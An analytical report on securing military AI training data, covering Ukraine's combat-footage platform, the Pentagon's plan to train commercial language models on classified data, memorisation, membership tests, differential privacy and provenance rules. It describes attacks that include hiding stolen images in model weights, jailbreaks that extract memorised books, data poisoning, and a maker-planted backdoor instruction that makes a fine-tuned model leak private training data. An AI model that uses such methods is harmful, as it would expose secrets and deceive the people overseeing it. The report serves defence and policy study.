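1. The company applies and the ministry vets it. The ministry excludes companies that are under sanctions, operate in occupied territory, or have Russian ties among their owners or managers. It has 30 days to review an application, according to Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a law firm's summary of Resolution 310. For the British competition, Britain's defence ministry chooses the companies, and Ukraine then carries out its export-control checks.
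2. The two sides sign an agreement. It sets out where and for how long the company may use the platform, whether it pays, whether it may involve subcontractors, how the ministry will monitor it and what happens if it breaks the rules.
3. The ministry prepares the data. It removes identifying details and releases the frames after a delay, so that they do not endanger soldiers who are still fighting.
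4. The company sends in its code for training and testing a model, and the platform runs the code on the data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself".
5. Someone reviews what is about to leave. Besides the model, this can include test scores, error messages and examples of mistakes, any of which might contain part of an image. Resolution 310 forbids access that would allow copying or extraction, but the published summaries do not describe how the ministry checks a finished model.
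6. The company takes the trained model and installs it in its product, while the images stay on the platform. Sending military AI products abroad requires a permit from Ukraine's export control service.

The platform follows security guidelines from NIST, which also ran the TrojAI tests, and large outside firms audit it every year.

### What users can still learn or change

These rules make ordinary copying much harder. A dishonest company on Avengers Labs can't browse the frames for gaps, as an opponent who downloads xView can, but it may still find some by testing its model. If the platform reports separate scores for each vehicle type, season and height, low scores will show where the data is thin. The ministry could return only a single overall score, but an honest developer needs the details to improve the model.

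A dishonest company could also try to hide pictures inside its model, since its own code writes the model file. Suppose a detector has 25 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number. The last 16 bits of each weight add precision that the detector hardly needs, so the code could overwrite them with 50 megabytes of other data, enough for about 500 compressed pictures of 100 kilobytes each. The platform could destroy these pictures by rounding every weight to 16 bits before release. A subtler method would be harder to stop, so vetting companies remains important even when the platform inspects their files.

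The platform also prevents most tampering by users. If a dishonest company on Avengers Labs cannot write to the shared data, it can plant a backdoor only in its own model, whereas a crowd worker who gives false labels harms everyone who trains on them. The people who collect, select and label the frames can still alter the data, as can the staff who run the platform and possibly its software suppliers.

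British companies will have to trust all of these people because they can't look through the Ukrainian frames, which for them are third-party data. Researchers found the background fault in MSTAR because they could examine the images. A company on Avengers Labs could run a similar test by submitting code that covers the vehicle in every frame, but it would first have to suspect the fault. Myronenko's description doesn't specify whether developers may see any sample frames, which would make such problems easier to notice.

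### Models in captured drones

An attacker can sometimes recover training examples from a trained model. Even if the company that trained the model guards it well, a drone carries a copy towards the enemy. The drone often needs the model on board to find a target, because it cannot send video to a distant computer if jamming cuts its link to the operator. Britain wants its companies to design for this situation.

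An enemy that brought down a drone intact and read its memory would have everything needed for a white-box attack, the most damaging kind in RAND's tests. More simply, it could photograph its own vehicles under several kinds of netting, run the pictures through the captured model and buy more of whichever netting worked best.

RAND's printed patches failed at a distance, but an attack drone flies right up to its target. The ministry says operators commonly pick the target and let the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. A pattern invisible at the start could become clear in those final seconds, though it would then have to divert a drone already on course.

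One captured model might also help an adversary counter other companies' drones, because more than 30 companies train on the same frames. A model from any of them would be a good surrogate for the rest, especially if they all started from the same public network. Companies could reduce this risk by using different architectures.

The enemy has many chances and needs to succeed only once. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 1 lost drone in 1,000 yields a readable model. The chance of at least one capture after n losses is:

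1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 63 percent after 1,000 losses and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Developers can encrypt the model and keep the key in memory that goes blank when the power fails, or fit a device that destroys the computer. Both measures add cost or weight to a drone that is meant to be cheap. Replacing the model frequently also helps, because a captured copy soon goes out of date.

No published account describes Russian forces recovering a working model trained on Avengers Labs from a drone. The danger follows from how these drones work, and it is not publicly known how well they are protected.

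### Camouflage and decoys in the training data

Russia can influence Ukraine's data without access to the platform, because its troops know that drones are filming them. But the peacetime disguises that Whitty suggested would not be enough, because in a war that has lasted years, Russia would have to keep changing how its equipment looks.

There is no public evidence that Russia has deliberately used decoys or camouflage to distort Ukraine's training data. Ukraine does collect examples of concealment, but crews hide their vehicles to survive, whether or not the footage is used to train a model. UNITED24 Media says models must learn from real footage how vehicles are concealed, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says AI systems at the front already detect concealed equipment and troops.

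If labellers mistake inflatable decoys for real tanks, the model learns to identify decoys as tanks and Ukraine wastes drones on them, though the model should still recognise real tanks. A new camouflage pattern is more dangerous because it can make the model miss real vehicles. Russia would gain most by keeping the pattern out of sight until an offensive, so that no training images show it beforehand.

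Verified strikes offer some protection against decoys because a burning tank looks different from a punctured inflatable one, but frames of targets that nobody attacked can't be checked this way.

Frequent updating is the main protection against new camouflage. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage lies in "the constant updating of data and imaging". But the delay that protects soldiers also slows updates for outside companies. If the ministry held frames back for 30 days and a company took another 14 to retrain its model and update its drones, at least 44 days would pass before those drones had a model trained on a new camouflage pattern. The ministry has not said how long the delay is. Its own models may adapt sooner if it trains them on frames it has not yet released.

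### Licensing combat data like weapons

An article in MIT Technology Review argues that states should license combat data as they license weapons. A government that sells missiles normally decides who may buy them, how buyers may use them and whether buyers may pass them on. Under the proposal, it would make the same decisions about footage that can be used to train weapons to find their targets.

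Ukraine's rules already partly provide for this. According to Asters, Resolution 310 counts databases and AI models developed under the project as military goods, which need a permit to be exported. Pangeanic argues that licences must cover a model's weights as well as the data, because an exported model can leak intelligence. Its chief executive has a commercial interest in how governments regulate data, but the captured drone shows why the weights matter. A licence that covered only the images would not restrict the model, which is the part that leaves the platform.

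A licence is harder to enforce for data than for missiles. An inspector can count the missiles in a depot, but copying a dataset leaves the original in place, and the copy may be impossible to trace. Licensing would therefore work best with a platform that keeps the images in one place. If customers of a library such as Enabled Intelligence's do receive copies, a licence would mainly be a way to punish misuse after it is discovered.

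The most serious objection is that the process is slow. Lehrer, writing about access to AI in the United States, attributes Ukraine's progress to sharing information as fast as it safely can, and says that new designs reach the trenches about a month after they leave the workbench. The ministry's review of an application can take that long. British companies have waited longer. Their competition opened a month after the agreement was signed and was to take several more weeks, with export checks to follow. By the time a company has a licence, jamming and camouflage may have changed so much that the drone it designed is of little use.

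Licensing also costs money. Ukrainian companies use the platform for free, so the state pays for the vetting, the audits and presumably the computers. The companies still have to document their owners, show that they meet the criteria and follow the confidentiality rules, which is easier for a large manufacturer than for the small workshops that make many of Ukraine's drones. Ukraine reduces this burden by approving a company for a set period, so that it can train on new frames without reapplying. But a company could come under Russian influence during that period and keep its access until the ministry noticed.

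## The Pentagon's plan to train commercial models on classified data

The Pentagon is planning to let companies train commercial language models on classified data, in an arrangement similar to Ukraine's, which lets companies train on its combat footage without taking the footage away. MIT Technology Review disclosed the plan in March 2026, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models on material that could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

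The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon intends to test how well the models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Owning the data does not settle who owns the trained copy, or whether the company may reuse what it learned from making it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found a clause for sharing data in both directions in the prototype contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts predate the plan, and many of the contract papers are heavily redacted.

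### Developments since March 2026

Nothing made public since March appears to show that the training has begun, but the government has taken steps that would make it easier. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX among the eight companies. The agreements are for running models on those networks, not training them there.

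In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to draw up a computing plan that includes high-security AI facilities, and 120 days to start data and model exchanges accessible from several closed networks. It also allows agencies to use customised AI where a standard commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs. It does not mention training on classified data, but its planned classified annex might.

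A section in Congress's 2027 defence bills would change the Pentagon's purchasing rules to keep government data from training commercial models, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). An earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025), had a similar rule against using such data without the Pentagon's authorisation. Neither would clearly block the plan, because a military version of a model that never leaves a government data centre is arguably not a commercial product. But both would make it harder for a company to use classified data to improve the version it sells to other customers.

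The Pentagon has also been changing suppliers. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Training on classified data would slow such a move, because the new supplier's model would have to be trained on the same data. The Pentagon would also have to guard or destroy its copy of the old model.

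### Reading a secret and learning it

Commercial models already process classified documents. The Decoder gives the analysis of targets in Iran as an example. The software places a document's text in the model's input along with the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing of the document remains in the model once the software clears the input.

The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. The tool can check each user's permissions first. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, says analysts can then retrieve only what their jobs require (The News International, *Can AI protect classified data?*). A mistake in the permissions could still expose a document, but an administrator can correct it without changing the model.

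Training a model on a classified report spreads information from the report across the model's weights, the same numbers that store everything else it has learned. Access to that information therefore can't be restricted separately, as it could be if it were in its own file, and every user of the model uses the same weights. A logistics officer who asks about a port might receive the name of an informant who works there, which the model learned from a report the officer was not cleared to read. Removing the name reliably could require retraining the model without that report.

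The limits of retrieval explain the interest in training. A model can take in only so many documents at once, and reading a few will not teach it to recognise a new radar signal or follow a particular agency's shorthand. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a Catch-22 in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool less useful.

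### Recovering text from a model

Memorisation is a model's storing of particular training examples so that someone can recover them. The standard test for it gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether it continues word for word. For a passage of 50 tokens, the chance of an exact continuation is the product of the chances of each token:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a 50 percent chance, it would produce the whole passage about once in a million billion attempts. To produce it half the time, the model must give each token a chance of about 98.6 percent on average. A model rarely reaches that average through ordinary skill at predicting English, so a high P is strong evidence of memorisation.

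Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that an attacker could recover training text without knowing how the documents began. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained memorised training text, including one person's contact details. Some memorised passages appeared in only one training document. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 training passages, partly by telling it to repeat one word forever.

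Later models can reproduce far longer texts. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could generate nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the same book from four commercial models. Some complied only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusals.

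| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue, and the book may still be in its weights.

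Refusals matter for the Pentagon's plan because a military customer may want fewer of them. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract papers described in Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A developer could train a model to accept military tasks and still refuse to recite its training data, but jailbreaks have defeated refusals to recite data as well as refusals to perform tasks.

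A famous novel is close to the worst case, since the web has many copies and quotations of it. A model is much less likely to reproduce word for word a secret that appears in only one report. The attacker also has to know what to ask for, though an insider who knows the standard heading of an agency's reports could type it with a likely date and see how the model continues.

Other features of the plan would increase memorisation. The secret collection would be small compared with the web, and developers often train on a small collection several times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes, or the plain text of about 75,000 reports of 1,000 words. This is only a rough guide to how much secret text a commercial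 model could hold, because such a model has already used much of its capacity on web text and the largest model in the study had only about 1.5 billion parameters.

### Testing whether a model has seen a record

A membership test estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Whether a record was included can itself be a military secret. An enemy with access to a model trained on American intercepts could check whether the model predicts any of the enemy's own messages unusually well. If it does, the enemy might suspect that the United States is reading its messages and change its codes.

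The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, meaning how badly the model predicts the text. A low loss suggests that the model has seen it before. But a routine message, such as a weather report in a fixed format, is easy for any model to predict. A stronger test therefore uses reference models, which the attacker trains both with and without the record, and calculates a ratio:

Λ = p(loss | record in training data) / p(loss | record not in training data)

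Here "loss" is the value the attacker measured on the target model, and the attacker uses the reference models to estimate how common that value is in each case. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the example was in the training data.

These tests have worked poorly on large language models. In 2024, Duan, Suri and colleagues found that most of the tests barely beat guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues had more success in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), after training many reference models with up to 1 billion parameters. But the AUC, the measure NIST used for backdoor detectors, stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

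The results are less reassuring for a small secret collection, because each text in these experiments was one among millions that the model typically saw once or a few times. Morris and colleagues found that membership is easier to detect when the dataset is small compared with the model's capacity. Even a test that performs poorly on average can confidently identify a few unusual records, and an intercepted message may well be unusual.

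An enemy would need access to the model, and would ideally also see the probability it gives each token. A military chat service can withhold those probabilities with almost no drawback, although a user can estimate some of them by asking the same question many times.

### Separate models for each clearance level

The simplest protection is to classify each model at the level of the most sensitive document it was trained on. Only people with Top Secret clearance could use a model trained on Top Secret reports, and the Pentagon would train another on Secret material for people with only Secret clearance. Each model could also learn from material at lower classification levels. This protects against a model revealing memorised material to people not cleared to see it, without the Pentagon having to measure how much the model has memorised.

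The most sensitive intelligence is also divided into compartments, and people with Top Secret clearance may see only the compartments their job requires. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of access, and training a separate model for each would be far too expensive. Even without compartments, training models from three suppliers at each of three clearance levels would mean nine models to update.

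Developers can reduce the cost with adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman, Khan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each group of documents and loaded only those the user was allowed to use. Ten compartments would need ten adapters, and deleting an adapter would delete what it had learned. But each adapter learns from only one compartment. If radio traffic and ship movements were recorded in different compartments, for example, no adapter would learn that a certain kind of traffic tends to precede a certain movement. A fully cleared user could still ask the model to compare documents from both.

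Sharing models between networks would complicate the plan. The exchanges that Trump ordered in June are meant to serve several networks, and someone can copy a model's weights from one network to another. Officials would have to decide how to classify the weights before sharing them, because inspection cannot prove that the weights retain nothing from a document used in training.

### Removing duplicates

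Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had found that models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Removing copies also shortens training, so it is the cheapest protection.

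Software that removes only identical passages would work less well on intelligence files. An agent's report might be reworded for a daily summary, then for a commander's briefing and an assessment that quotes the briefing, and the software would keep every version. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that a passage with small changes can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A stricter filter could remove similar passages too, but it would also discard matching reports from independent sources, which analysts value as corroboration.

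### Training across sites and on encrypted data

An agency may refuse to hand its files to another agency's data centre. Federated learning lets several sites train one model while each keeps its own data. A coordinator sends the model to every site, the sites train it on their own records, and the coordinator combines the results:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ) / n

Here wᵢ is the set of weights from site i, nᵢ is the number of records at that site, and n is the total across all m sites. The process repeats until the model stops improving. No single site holds all the records, so a thief who breaks into one gets only the records stored there.

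The finished model can still memorise records from every site. The weights that sites return during training can also reveal data. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees a site's gradients can sometimes reconstruct the images or text it trained on. The sites can use cryptography so that the coordinator sees only the sum of their updates, but this makes harmful updates from one site harder to notice. Nobody can inspect another site's data either, so a dishonest employee at one site could plant a backdoor in the shared model. The sites also need secure links with enough capacity to exchange large models repeatedly.

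Encrypted computation addresses a different danger, that the people who run the computers will read the data. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none of them holds all of it. Both are extremely slow for large models. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, and training takes far more computation than generating text.

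Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the operator's software cannot read, usually with a modest loss of speed. But the buyer has to trust the chip, and in October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker must open the server and attach a device to its memory, which guards and locks at an accredited data centre should prevent.

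All these methods protect data during training. The finished model still gives users readable answers, so encryption does not stop it from repeating a secret.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only protection of this group that puts a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about a record. It compares two training runs, one with the record and one without it. If the resulting models are nearly indistinguishable, nobody can learn much about the record from either. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

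P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The result can be the model itself or anything produced with it, such as an answer that contains a certain code name.

A probability can change by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7, at ε = 1 and up to about 3,000 at ε = 8. The table applies this limit to a code name that a model would produce by chance once in a million answers if it had not been trained on the report containing the name. The table leaves out δ, which developers normally set far below one in a million.

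| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest possible chance of the code name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit |

The same limit applies to membership tests. An enemy who thought it equally likely that the United States had or had not trained on a message could become at most 73 percent sure at ε = 1 and at most 99.97 percent sure at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

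The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a secret appears in k records, removing it means changing all k. Each change can multiply the probability by e^ε, so together they can multiply it by e^(kε), and the secret is protected only at about kε. A code name in eight reports has the same protection at ε = 1 as a name in one report at ε = 8. The allowance δ grows even faster, to as much as k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ.

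To achieve differential privacy, developers usually calculate a separate gradient for each training example in a batch and shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example has too much influence. Before adjusting the weights, they add random noise to the sum of the gradients to hide whether any one example was present.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents and detected no memorisation. The method made the model less capable, and VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

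A classified report of 4,000 tokens would fill about four of those sequences. If an informant's name appeared in all four, it would be protected at about ε = 8, not 2. At 12 sequences, the formula for δ gives a number above 1, so the name no longer has any guaranteed protection. The Pentagon could instead treat everything about one informant as a single record, but someone would have to find all of it, and training would require more noise or the model would learn less from each source.

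The noise that differential privacy adds does the most damage when the dataset is small. With a million examples, the useful signal adds up while the noise stays about the same size, but with a few thousand, the noise can overwhelm the signal. Developers can limit the damage by starting with a model trained on public text and applying differential privacy only while training it on the classified data. This protects the classified data but makes the military more dependent on the public text.

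Differential privacy also conflicts with what intelligence agencies want, because it is designed to stop a model from learning anything that depends on one record. A report from one well-placed source may be the only evidence that a missile battery has moved. Differential privacy suits general skills, such as recognising a type of aircraft or writing in an agency's format. Retrieval is a better choice for individual facts, because each report stays in a file with its own access rules.

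### Classified training on a web-trained model

The military versions would start from commercial models, so the classified data would be added late to a model trained mostly on the web. A hypothetical agency with 10 million usable reports of 1,000 tokens each would have 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the 11 trillion tokens in the rule of thumb for a large model.

Data added late in training can still change a model considerably. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, post-training removed most of the planted slant. Training on classified reports could correct false claims about a militia or a radar that few web pages cover, if the reports cover the same subject and are accurate. It is less likely to remove a hidden command like the one Hu and colleagues planted, because the reports would probably never contain the trigger.

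For a narrow task such as finding aircraft, an agency with enough labelled pictures of its own would not need outside data. The Decoder notes that earlier contracts for training military models involved older computer vision systems, which need far less data than a chatbot. The Pentagon's preliminary tests with satellite pictures might show whether a large commercial model does this work well enough to justify the extra exposure.

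Training somebody else's model on secret data can also expose that data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhexin Zhang et al., Tsinghua University, 2025) showed that a model's maker can prepare it to reveal the data a customer later trains it on. The maker trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After the customer trains it on private examples, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from those too. Using only the finished model's answers, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 private training questions word for word under practical conditions.

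The experiment used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The Pentagon's May agreements include suppliers of open-source models, according to Michael. There is no sign that any of them has carried out this attack. The attack also requires someone to enter the instruction into the trained copy. An outsider could not do that on a closed network, but a cleared user working for the adversary could.

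## Rules for recording and checking where data came from

The TrojAI programme found that inspecting a finished model can't rule out tampering, so a military buyer also needs to know what went into the model. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has handled or changed it. In May 2025, security agencies from four countries published advice on keeping such records, and the US Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to set its own security rules for AI.

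### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices and covers three dangers: data that was already bad when a developer obtained it, data that someone deliberately alters, and drift, in which the inputs a model receives gradually stop resembling its training data. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the cyber security agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks.

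None of the guidance is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says that defence contractors and the owners of national security systems are "encouraged" to review it. The guidance is also voluntary in Britain, whose National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote it.

The agencies advise developers to use authoritative sources where they can, log the path data takes through a system, encrypt the data, limit who can access it and erase old drives securely. They want user feedback that goes back into a model to meet the same security standards as training data. That would include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that NSA analysts give. They also say that a system's output should generally carry the same classification as its input.

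Some of the advice on finding bad data is weaker. The NSA and its partners recommend removing statistically unusual examples before training. If only 200 of 100,000 vehicle pictures show missile launchers, those pictures may look unusual, and an automatic filter could delete the examples the force most needs.

Another suggestion is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' 250-document study, published five months later, suggests that developers can't rely on this, because the extra clean text used to train larger models did not weaken the attack.

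The agencies also suggest using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack, since drift is usually slow and an attack tends to cause an abrupt change. But if an opponent fed in false reports a few at a time, the effect would look like drift, and a backdoor would not show up until someone used the trigger.

### How hashes and signatures work

Most of the record-keeping advice depends on the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its fingerprint from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. No known method can find a second file with the same fingerprint as the first, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that nobody has changed the file.

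Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 400 million pictures would total about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A hash alone does not show who made it, so someone who broke into a publisher's website could replace a picture and its hash together. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The publisher calculates a hash of the whole index, including the web addresses, labels and picture hashes, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one label in the index has been changed. This protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, because anyone who stole it could sign an altered index.

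The NSA and its partners want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. They recommend keeping these revisions in a ledger to which people can add entries but from which they cannot quietly remove any. One way to build such a ledger is to include each entry's predecessor in its hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint of entry i. Altering entry 50 changes its fingerprint, and therefore the fingerprint of every entry after it. An administrator who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so someone else has to hold a signed copy of the latest fingerprint.

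If the ledger fails its check when a training run begins, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. They accept that developers may sometimes need to delete old material, which a strict ledger makes awkward.

### A picture replaced after the index was made

Suppose that in January a publisher finds a photograph of a T-72 tank on a hobbyist's website. The publisher adds the photograph's address, the label "tank" and a hash of the file to an index, then signs the index. In June the hobbyist lets the domain lapse. An opponent buys it and puts a picture of a lorry at the same address. In August an army's contractor downloads the images listed in the index.

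The contractor's software calculates the hash of the downloaded picture and discards the picture because its hash differs from the one in the index, as the agencies recommend. Without the hash in the index, the contractor would train a model on a lorry labelled "tank".

The same check rejects harmless changes. Many websites re-compress pictures to save bandwidth, and a re-compressed photograph of the T-72 looks the same to a person but contains different bytes.

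| What happened to the picture | Does the hash match? | What the contractor does |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | Yes | Keeps a good picture |
| An opponent replaced it after the publisher made the index | No | Discards a bad picture |
| The website re-compressed it | No | Discards a good picture |
| An opponent replaced it before the publisher made the index | Yes | Keeps a bad picture |

As an invented example, suppose that the index has a million pictures, that websites have re-compressed 100,000 of them and that an opponent has replaced another 100. The check rejects all 100,100, of which about 0.1 percent are hostile. The contractor either loses a tenth of the collection or pays someone to look through the rejects, which would take about 200 working days at 500 pictures a day.

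A looser fingerprint, based on how a picture looks rather than on its exact bytes, would match most re-compressed copies. It would also be easier for an attacker to evade, because a picture with a faint trigger pattern spread over it might still match.

The publisher has to calculate the hash when it checks the picture. Some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired when the collection came out. If its makers had downloaded the pictures again on release day to calculate hashes, they could have recorded a valid hash for a replaced picture. The agencies advise publishers to revisit their addresses periodically and to remove or flag anything that has changed.

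### Data that was false when someone signed it

A valid signature shows that data has not changed since a particular person or organisation vouched for it, but not that the data was true. A signed copy of the Defense Intelligence Agency's false entry for the school in Minab would have passed every check, as would a signed photograph of an inflatable tank labelled "tank".

The NSA guidance acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a picture that record its origin and any edits. They give context but cannot by themselves establish whether the content is true. The agencies advise checking a dataset "as much as possible" for false or malicious material before accepting it, work that again falls to the experts whose time is scarce.

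Signatures are more useful after someone discovers a fault. If an expert finds that one annotator labelled a launcher as a lorry, a signed ledger lets the force pull every other label by that annotator, correct them and retrain the model. This would work at a firm such as Enabled Intelligence, which knows its workers. On a crowd-work site, a signature might lead only to an anonymous account that its owner has abandoned.

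### The advice on web data and commercial models

The NSA and its partners consider the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described to be practical threats, and repeat the researchers' cost estimates and their advice to Wikipedia about its snapshots. The agencies warn that reviewers can still miss a subtle edit that looks valid to a person but affects what a model learns.

Pages that a crawler gathers from across the web are harder to protect, because no publisher has checked them and there is no approved original to fingerprint. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to plant it on all of them.

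The Pravda network already publishes the same claims on about 150 websites, so a rule based on how many sites repeat a claim would favour it. Such a rule would also work badly for the subjects on which armed forces most need help, because a true report about an obscure militia may appear on only one page, and the rule would discard it.

The agencies advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists. An armed force that buys a commercial language model leaves this checking to the supplier, so the agencies want the supplier to describe its sources and certify that the training data contained no "known" compromised data. A supplier that had barely looked could honestly sign that statement. Evidence of how well the supplier's filters work would be more informative, and the agencies ask for it where possible. But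 they call filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress enacted the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections deal with the security of the Pentagon's AI.

Section 1512 gave the secretary of defence 180 days, or until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists the threats the policy must address, including model tampering, data leaks, malicious prompts and supply chain attacks. Training data is not on the list, although a poisoned dataset could reasonably count as a supply chain attack.

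The section also requires a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon protects its AI and where the gaps are. Three weeks before that date, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due.

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework that addresses data poisoning, insider threats and data theft, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section explicitly covers training data, since the systems it applies to include the "data used in the development of such system". The Pentagon must then change its purchasing regulations, or do something similar, to make contractors follow the framework. Until it does, the section places no duties on contractors.

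Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rule. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares Section 1513 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took years to come into force. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on CMMC and similar schemes where feasible. That may save time, but a scheme designed to prevent leaks will not catch an authorised worker who enters a false label.

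The wording leaves other gaps. It applies to organisations that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so it doesn't cover the publisher of a free dataset, and it would cover a subcontractor only if the Pentagon required its contractors to pass the duty on. The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems. A small model that steers a cheap drone might rank low, even though an opponent could have good reason to tamper with it.

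Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security gained. This could favour hashes, which are quick to compute, over a second expert review of every label.

Section 6602 of the act requires the chief information officer of the intelligence agencies, which include the NGA, to write model contract terms covering rights to AI datasets, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Without such rights, a buyer may be unable to demand the data for an audit.

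### The 2027 bill

The act for fiscal year 2027 is not yet law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026).

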